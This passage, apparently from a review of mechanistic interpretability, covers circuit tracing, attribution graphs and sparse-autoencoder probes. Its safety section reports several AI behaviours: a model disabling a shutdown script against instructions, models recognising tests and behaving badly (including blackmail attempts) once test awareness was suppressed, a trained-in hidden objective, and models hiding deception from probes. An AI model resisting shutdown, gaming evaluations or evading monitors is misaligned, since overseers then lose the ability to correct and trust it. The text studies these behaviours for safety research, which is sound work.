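In Yin and Steinhardt's models, induction heads mattered less for few-shot accuracy as size increased. Their lead over function-vector heads in improving predictions later in the context also shrank. If both trends continued, the 2022 thesis would fit the largest models worse than small ones. But Kapl and colleagues built models with the same depth and training data that still relied on induction heads to different degrees, so parameter count alone is a poor basis for that prediction.

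## Tracing circuits in large language models

Removing a group of heads shows whether a model needs them, but not how they work with the rest of the model. The second claim of *Zoom In* was that people can study whole circuits rigorously. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research attempted this for a small piece of English grammar in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

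### The indirect object circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and the model can solve it by outputting the name that appears only once.

GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which makes that name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Its probability averaged only 49%, since many other words can follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case but reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it scores the answers more strictly.

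Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, then replaced one head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They made the replacement only along chosen routes to a later component. If the right name's lead shrank, that route carried information the task needed. In the order of the computation, the circuit works like this:

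1. Previous-token heads copy the first "John" into the position of the next word, "went".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to "went". Both pass on the position of the first "John".
3. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They write it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
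4. Three name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Because copying the word that followed the first "John" would wrongly produce "went", the later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to that "John". To check this, the researchers replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences with different position information. This reduced the correct name's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position reduced the lead by less than 8% as much.

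These heads had also passed the usual test on repeated random tokens, which correctly identified where they attend but could not have shown what the rest of the model does with their output. Wang and colleagues tested thoroughly which heads pass information to which, but their explanation of how each head works is less complete. They did not work out how the heads encode the position, and for lack of time they skipped the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had used on two-layer models.

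### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over. The researchers guessed that the model learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. Similar compensation may be why removing induction heads from GPT-2 had so little effect on copying.

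Wang and colleagues therefore set three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average lead of the right name in the whole model M, and let F(C) be its average lead when only the circuit C is left working.

**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the lead.

**Completeness** requires the two to stay close when the same heads K are missing from both:

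|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K in C.

If a model has two duplicate mechanisms, a circuit that contains only one of them is faithful but fails this test, because removing that mechanism disables the circuit while the model can still use the other. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small differences between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead.

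**Minimality** requires each head to make a noticeable difference after some other set of heads has been removed. Every head passed, though some made a difference of only about 1% of the original lead.

The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. The paper describes this as 1.1% of the model because it counts each head separately at each word of the sentence. The circuit also needs the MLP layers, which the researchers left intact and did not explain. The model still worked when most of these layers were removed one at a time, but failed when all of them after the first were removed together.

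Faithfulness turned out to be a weak test. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the model by only 0.1, a better score than the full circuit's 0.46. Negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, so removing them along with heads that raise it can leave the total nearly unchanged. F is also an average, so a circuit could score well while being much too confident on half the sentences and useless on the rest.

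The scores also depend on how a head is removed. Setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, so Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs with their averages. Suppose a head outputs 5 for one name and 3 for another, and a later component is tuned to inputs of about 4. Replacing the output with the average, 4, removes only the information about the name, whereas setting it to zero also disrupts the later component.

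The choice of average also affects what the result means. The researchers averaged over sentences that followed the same grammatical template with three different names, so the heads outside the circuit could still signal that a name should come next, but not which name was repeated. The 87% score therefore means that the circuit explains most of the choice between the two names. It gives little information about why the model outputs a name at all. Averaging over a different set of sentences would have tested a different claim.

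The researchers used the circuit to design sentences that should confuse the model. They added a sentence that repeated the right name, so that both names were duplicates. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence did not cause the errors by itself. The prediction succeeded, but the researchers admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

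### Automating the search

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call circuit discovery the leading task of mechanistic interpretability. Much of the work is repetitive and can be automated. A typical method treats the model as a graph, replaces the signal on one connection at a time and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The remaining connections form a candidate circuit. The method doesn't show what any of the heads do, and its result depends on the kind of replacement and the cut-off for deleting a connection, both of which the researchers choose.

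Researchers have also tried giving the whole investigation to AI agents. The indirect object circuit has a known answer to test them against, but an agent that appears to rediscover it may only be recalling the published paper. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit when asked about it, including the main kinds of head and the identifying numbers of some heads, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

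### From one prompt to an attribution graph

Attention heads are large components that do many unrelated things in different contexts, and the indirect object circuit had left out the MLP layers. Anthropic's next method addressed both problems by building circuits from learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The method has five steps.

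**1. Replace the MLP layers.** A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model. A *transcoder* instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream x at its own layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP from that layer on:

fᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x),

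ŷ(ℓ) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(ℓ).

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The sum covers all features in layer ℓ and earlier layers, and dᵢ(ℓ) is the direction that feature i adds at layer ℓ. Training makes ŷ(ℓ) match the real output y(ℓ) in every layer, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.

Letting features write to many layers makes the explanation shorter. On one prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it misdescribes the model if the model does strengthen the signal step by step.

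**2. The researchers hold the rest fixed.** They run the real model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and keep these constant. They also add an error term, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), wherever the transcoder's output is inaccurate. These terms guarantee that the stand-in gives exactly the model's output on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

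**3. Calculate the graph.** With attention and rescaling fixed, every feature's input is a plain sum. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

fₛ × w(s → t),

where w adds up all the direct routes between them through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a feature about capitals, and 0.2 from an error term. Its total input is 2.5, and Texas supplies 60% of it.

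**4. Prune.** Even a short prompt can have millions of connections. To find the important ones, the researchers take the size of each connection as a share of everything flowing into its target. If A is the table of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so a person groups related features by hand.

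**5. Intervene.** The graph describes the stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify groups of features in the real model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state first, or it might have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin".

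In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model appears to use both the two-step route and the shortcut.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. The model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

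The swap is convincing because it changes the model's answer to the particular one predicted, which general damage to the model would not do. The changes in other features are weaker evidence because the procedure holds activations constant up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on the model's output. They also settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

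### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they stress that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In a case study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the transcoder had failed to capture the plan.

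The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and reconstructs the MLP outputs with a normalized error of 21.7%. The error is only about 11.5% for the 18-layer model that kept its top prediction on just half of the test prompts. Those prompts were fairly hard, however, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded any that the model completed with over 80% confidence.

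The error can also fall in the part of the computation being studied. In one example, Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the important nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognized the request.

They also tested the connections more broadly by ablating features. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, which is good enough to make the graphs a useful source of hypotheses. But predictions became much worse many layers after the change, and larger dictionaries increased the errors in the predicted size of the effects.

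People outside Anthropic can try the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for tracing circuits in models with public weights and a website for exploring the resulting graphs.

### Induction as a blind spot

The method takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why a head attends to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the next word should be "Sally". An induction head would attend to the earlier "Sally" *because* "Aunt" came before it, but the attribution graph for Haiku only connects that "Sally" to the output. They concede that this is arguably a step backwards from the 2021 work.

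The gap affects multiple-choice questions as well as repeated names. When the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features on the option labelled B. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct option, because that step happened in the attention.

Learned features can help here too. An attention score depends on the current position and an earlier one. If each of these is a sum of features, with strengths f and g and directions d, the score splits into pairs:

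score = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (dₐᵀ QᵀK d_b).

One pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The feature-interaction method that Kamath and colleagues published later in 2025 follows this general idea. The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 235 active features at each position, there can be around 55,000 feature pairs for two tokens in a single head, and the reason for an attention pattern may be spread over several heads.

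### Training models with fewer connections

All these methods try to simplify a model after training. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers of 2025 are instead trained with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero. In an ordinary network, a neuron might take input from 1,000 others, each with 1,000 inputs of its own, so tracing it back two layers means following a million paths. With ten inputs per neuron, there are only 100.

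Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design. It brings back an advantage of the curve circuit, because the connections belong to the model itself and don't depend on a second trained network. But a circuit found in a sparse model explains only that model unless researchers can show that an ordinary model uses the same mechanism.

### Reading the steps without tracing the circuit

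In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for the intermediate results of a computation without mapping the circuit that produces them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream h at position t affects the final layer at that position and every later one t′, then average over 1,000 prompts:

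J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J(ℓ), rescales the result and applies U, which the model normally uses to compute word scores. The averaging is meant to separate the activation's general tendency to promote a word from its effects specific to one context.

The word "spider" is in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens also gives each word a direction in the residual stream. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

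They repeated such swaps on 50 two-step prompts. The expected new answer ranked first in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction might already contain some "6", so the researchers tested this by also swapping the answers directly. The animal swap had to be made earlier in the network than the answer swap to work, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it looks up the number of legs.

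The researchers also tested whether these directions are special. They found each intermediate concept by a separate method and split its representation into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions later in the computation.

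Only some of the model's behavior depends on these directions. In a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and reasoning while the rest runs automatically. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

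The two-step results support those from Dallas and Texas, using a different tool, newer models and a success rate measured over a fixed set of prompts. But the lens mainly finds concepts that a single token can express, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. More importantly for the claim about circuits, it shows that "spider" is an intermediate step but not which parts of the model produced it. The paper comes from the company that makes the models, and outside checks have barely begun. *J-Space*, an essay on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

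### What changed after 2020

| | Curve circuit (2020–21) | Indirect object circuit (2022) | Attribution graph (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Neurons | Attention heads | Learned features |
| Connections | Weights | Effects of replacing activations | Weights multiplied by activations |
| Covers | Any image | One kind of sentence | One prompt |
| Human time | Months for ten neurons | Not reported | One to two hours for the overall picture |
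| Hardest test | Writing the weights by hand | Removing heads from circuit and model alike | Swapping features to get a predicted answer |

The basic plan is still to divide the network into parts, label them, find the connections and test the result by intervening. The parts are now features instead of neurons, and researchers still label most of them by looking at the examples that activate them.

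The method saves human time, but less than it first appears to. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes. However, somebody must first train the transcoder, and follow-up experiments take longer. If a failed prompt takes as long as a successful one, a success rate of a quarter means four to eight hours for each satisfying explanation. That is still very fast compared with the work on curve detectors, although each explanation covers one prompt instead of a family of neurons.

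The largest loss is the ability to read a mechanism from the weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate a fixed weight between any two features, but many of these weights connect features that are never active together. These weights have no effect in practice and obscure the ones that do. The researchers therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. The result is easier to interpret, but it depends on the text used to measure activity, and it represents inhibition poorly because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active alongside it.

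They had most success with addition, where they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku combines the 6 and the 9 to get a final digit of 5, while others estimate the total. Features for pairs of digits, such as "6 and 9", come before features for the sum. This extra step is needed because a feature that fires when g(x) + h(y) + b is above zero, where x and y are the two numbers, cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it fires for the first two sums, it must also fire for at least one of the others.

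Even here, the account doesn't predict every result. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the final digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues hoped that anyone who understood a circuit could predict the effect of changing a particular weight. In the coarser tests of 2025, researchers usually change a whole group of features by a large amount, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the strongest effect. This can show that a proposed step exists and matters, but it is much weaker evidence than the handwritten curve detectors provided. Nobody has yet rebuilt a mechanism of this kind in a commercial language model from a description of how it works.

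## Whether the approach has helped make AI systems safer

Olsson and colleagues opened their 2022 paper on induction heads with the hope that people who understood a language model's internal structures could fix its safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of more powerful models. They also had safety reasons to study induction heads in particular. Dangerous abilities might appear abruptly in training, and the phase change let researchers study one abrupt change closely. In-context learning also makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long prompt.

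A finding can be true without helping to make AI systems safer. The two-head circuit is a real mechanism in small transformers, but none of the safety uses described below relies on induction heads. A method can also improve safety even though nobody understands the model very well.

Critics have long doubted the practical value of this research. Räuker and colleagues, and Stephen Casper, complained that interpretability had given engineers little they could use. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are too complex to be explained this way. A sceptic in the online debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* pointed out that existing explanations account for little of a model's performance, but accepted that a new field can become useful gradually. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford advises judging the research claim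 by claim, because he has seen many unfashionable topics in AI become central.

### Detecting harmful prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested one such claim on a safety task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use sparse autoencoders to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to serve more ambitious purposes, they should already be useful for something that could be measured without reference to interpretability.

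The baseline was a linear probe on the activations h in layer 20 of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters:

score = w · h + b.

The probe learns one weight for every dimension of h. The alternative was a sparse probe that could use only k of the autoencoder's features:

score = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ + b, with at most k of the weights wᵢ different from zero.

The team trained both on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. A jailbroken prompt still counted as harmful if the model complied with it.

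The important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were absent from the probes' training data. The researchers expected the sparse probe to do better on this test because it might have to rely on a few relevant concepts, such as violence or danger, while a dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit accidental differences between the two sets of training prompts.

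They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, the sparse probe did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

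Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's *reconstruction* of the activations, to see whether it had lost relevant information. These probes performed worse than probes on the original activations by the following amounts:

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Similar prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

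If these are differences in AUROC, a loss of 0.048 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one about one time in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the original activations. The autoencoder therefore discards information that matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts. This result is consistent with faults found by other tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, found that three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features in artificial data.

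The comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had helped the team clean the data. One of the best features for separating the original prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A linear probe would presumably have exploited this difference too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They also compared probes on a wide range of datasets. Autoencoders did better on some, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

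A few results are more favorable to autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) cites a study in which they helped detect personal information, although other methods did better on English-only text. After its own negative result and similar failures elsewhere, the DeepMind team stopped prioritizing autoencoder research but kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring models.

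### What the failure counts against

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. He argued that such classifiers might not generalise better than a linear probe even if the autoencoder had found all the right features.

Marks pointed out that somebody who uses a linear probe only to classify prompts isn't interpreting anything. When such a probe outperforms an autoencoder, the task didn't need interpretability. This argument defends autoencoders but somewhat weakens the case for interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that many results together had changed his mind. He thought that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find important tasks where they help.

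Smith and colleagues could not tell why their sparse probes failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or it may be one that the autoencoder missed. The explanation matters a great deal for the theory of features, but makes little difference to a company that needs to detect harmful prompts today, because the linear probe works and takes little compute.

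Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where no available data can separate good behaviour from bad. Suppose a model learns to give the answer its human trainers *believe* is correct. Whenever the trainers are right, this looks the same as giving the answer the model itself represents as correct. More examples of the same kind don't help, but researchers might be able to tell the two mechanisms apart by looking inside the model.

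His earlier work on a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies shows both the promise and the difficulty. The researchers stopped the classifier from relying on gender by picking out gender-related features, without needing data that separated gender from occupation. But deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. One commenter doubted that such problems would be common in practice if developers spent as much effort on data as on interpretability.

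A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, which the DeepMind team supervised, gives Marks's argument some support. Every example in their training data contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. They succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The method could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

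### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further and gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It recommended that researchers choose a *proxy task*, something measurable on current models that represents progress towards a safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented the change as a way to test ideas on today's models. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

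The team's main scientific reason was slow progress. The reconstruction errors of autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing, and ablations were still hard to interpret because components compensated for one another. Newer models also reason in long chains and use external tools, which means much of what matters happens over many steps rather than in predicting one token.

Its investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the approach works. The model had to solve a series of maths problems in a computer terminal. It learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. This may explain behaviour that looks like self-preservation.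 When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

The researchers did not need access to the model's activations for this. The explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The method also depends on a model writing down its real reasons. One reader of the later debate worried that a capable model could hide its thoughts and pass every behavioural test.

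Another reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance, let alone promised them within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that open-ended research may produce the biggest breakthroughs but argues that too many researchers already prefer it. Its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations according to their goals and assumptions. Two of these are the pragmatic approach, whose goal is safety interventions that researchers can test on proxy tasks, and the ambitious approach, whose goal is a complete account of the mechanisms.

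### What internal analysis has found

Marks and others at Anthropic ran an auditing exercise to test whether researchers can discover a problem in a model without knowing what it is. One team trained a hidden objective into a model, and other teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that several teams found the problem and that some made productive use of interpretability tools.

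This is closer to a real safety investigation than finding a circuit for a known behaviour, because the investigators had no description of what to look for. It is less clear that they needed to look inside the model, since they also had a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, did well on the same task. The exercise shows that features can lead people to a hidden objective, but not that using them reveals anything other methods would miss. When a problem arises by accident, a developer may have no obviously suspicious documents to search.

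The pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, provides a better case for internal analysis. According to Google DeepMind, the model scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. It had also become much better at recognising tests, so the score was little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Making the tests more realistic is difficult when the model can recognise text written by another AI system.

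Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to make the model less aware that it was in a test. In its simplest form, a steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts:

v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that suggests normal use).

The researchers then subtract a multiple of v from the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h − αv,

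where α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. The ordinary tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the rate had practical value because it showed that the original score was misleading.

The 8% does not directly measure how often the model would misbehave in normal use. The vector may also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could cause some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. The result also depends on the choice of vector. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours that appeared with the successful vector.

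The result also supports the circuits programme only in part. Lindsey's team did not need to trace how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than a vector derived from a single pair of prompts. DeepMind classifies the work as a use of model internals for control rather than as mechanistic interpretability. The work relies on the idea in *Zoom In* that a concept can correspond to a direction in the activations, but not on the claim that people can understand the circuits.

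Developers' safety reports also contain findings that came from reading text. For the report on Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind researchers read transcripts of the model's training and found some awareness of being evaluated and odd expressions of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". They got this useful evidence about the model without examining its activations.

Autoencoders have done better in open-ended exploration. While studying why models make up facts, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across features that seemed to respond to whether the model had information about a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make a model make up an answer instead of claiming ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked an easy question. The DeepMind team values this work mainly as evidence that the method can discover unexpected mechanisms, because the finding itself may not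 apply to future systems.

### The case for deeper understanding

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something much more reliable than these examples. He compares it to an MRI scan that would detect deception, power-seeking and other problems in an advanced model. In 2025 he expected interpretability to reach this standard within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He admitted that there was still a gap between the science and its practical value, even for someone who knew every feature and circuit.

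None of the cases above comes close to a general scan of this kind, since each concerns one planted objective, one suspected behaviour or one surprising feature. Researchers would also need reason to trust a scan that found no problem, which is harder than finding an example of one. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, compared with the 30 million or so features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. If so, a dictionary of that size could easily miss the concept researchers needed to find.

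Leo Gao of OpenAI defended complete understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after the DeepMind team announced its change of course. He argues that better understanding makes it easier to distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as honest cooperation and scheming. He compares this to finding a software bug with a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step, instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

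Gao disputes that ambitious research lacks measurable progress. He reports that OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks about as complex as indirect object identification with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, compared with 1,664 channels across the heads in the 2022 circuit. The researchers also used a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text rather than over similar sentences. Gao acknowledges that these circuits come from specially trained models, but guesses that the methods could be extended to existing ones. He also says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

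In a reply to Gao's essay, a commenter questions whether full understanding is possible, since a capable model contains far more detail about the world than one person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't completely avoid the problem, because a person would still have to rule out that some other part of the model changes the answer. The commenter still supports much of this research, partly because it may apply to AI systems very different from today's.

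Another reader defends the ambitious approach by arguing that safety signals become less reliable when developers train on them. Training a model to satisfy a probe for deception may teach it to hide deception from the probe. A deeper account of the mechanism could help developers correct the cause instead. This advantage is plausible, but nobody in the exchange offers a case where a full mechanistic account has repaired a deceptive model.

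David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, makes a broader case for patience in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He compares practical interpretability to spectacle-making in Venice around 1600. Galileo used lenses of the same glass to look at the sky, which had no immediate practical purpose, and found evidence that changed people's understanding of the universe. A reader objected that Galileo was already trying to answer important questions about astronomy, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. The example therefore supports long-term research on important questions more than undirected curiosity, and it can't be used to predict which current project will turn out to resemble the telescope.

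The circuits researchers had always expected the practical benefits to come late. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described their work as laying a foundation, with superposition as the problem to solve first and larger models to follow. That order is reasonable for a science, but safety research has to produce results before dangerous systems arrive. Amodei thought extremely powerful AI could come as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the earliest date he gave for a reliable scan of a model's internals.

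Barez and colleagues warn that partial explanations of a model can create false confidence, and that work on them takes resources from other safety measures. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and recommend using mechanistic and behavioural evidence together. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was valuable because it led people to trust a reassuring test result less. A developer would need much stronger evidence that an internal scan is reliable before treating a scan that found nothing wrong as a reason to release a model.

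## How the papers persuaded readers and became a starting point

Researchers took up the circuits approach years before most of the safety findings, so practical results cannot explain why it spread. In 2020 readers had an essay about one image classifier, with a few worked examples and three claims that its writers called speculative. The essay also proposed what kind of science interpretability should be, and some early readers valued this proposal at least as much as the examples.

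### A science like biology

Olah and colleagues opened "Zoom In" with examples of new instruments that created new fields by letting scientists look more closely. Microscopes revealed cells and led to cell biology, and X-ray crystallography helped reveal the structure of DNA. They suggested that visualizations of neurons might have brought deep learning to a similar, though more modest, turning point.

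"Zoom In" returns to the microscope at the end. Olah and colleagues wrote that it had little effect on science for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. They thought interpretability researchers were anxious that others found their work too qualitative to be scientific, and they pointed out that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects pictures as evidence on principle, but it doesn't help a reader tell an informative picture from a misleading one. Geirhos and colleagues later showed how misleading a feature visualization can be.

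Olah and colleagues also drew on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, after Tom McGrath of DeepMind pointed out the connection. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers share a paradigm, so they broadly agree on what to study, which methods to use and how to judge a result. Without a paradigm, they struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability lacked one. Researchers trained in deep learning wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, while those who studied how people use computers wanted user studies. The essay proposed borrowing the standards of natural science instead. Researchers would study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and make empirical claims about it that could turn out to be false.

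This changed what could count as a result. Explaining ten neurons doesn't raise a benchmark score, but it could now be a finding in the way that a biologist's description of a new type of cell is, even if nobody has a use for it. The proposal also made two awkward kinds of test seem less important. In the user studies of 2021, for example, ordinary photographs helped people predict a neuron's response better than feature visualizations did.

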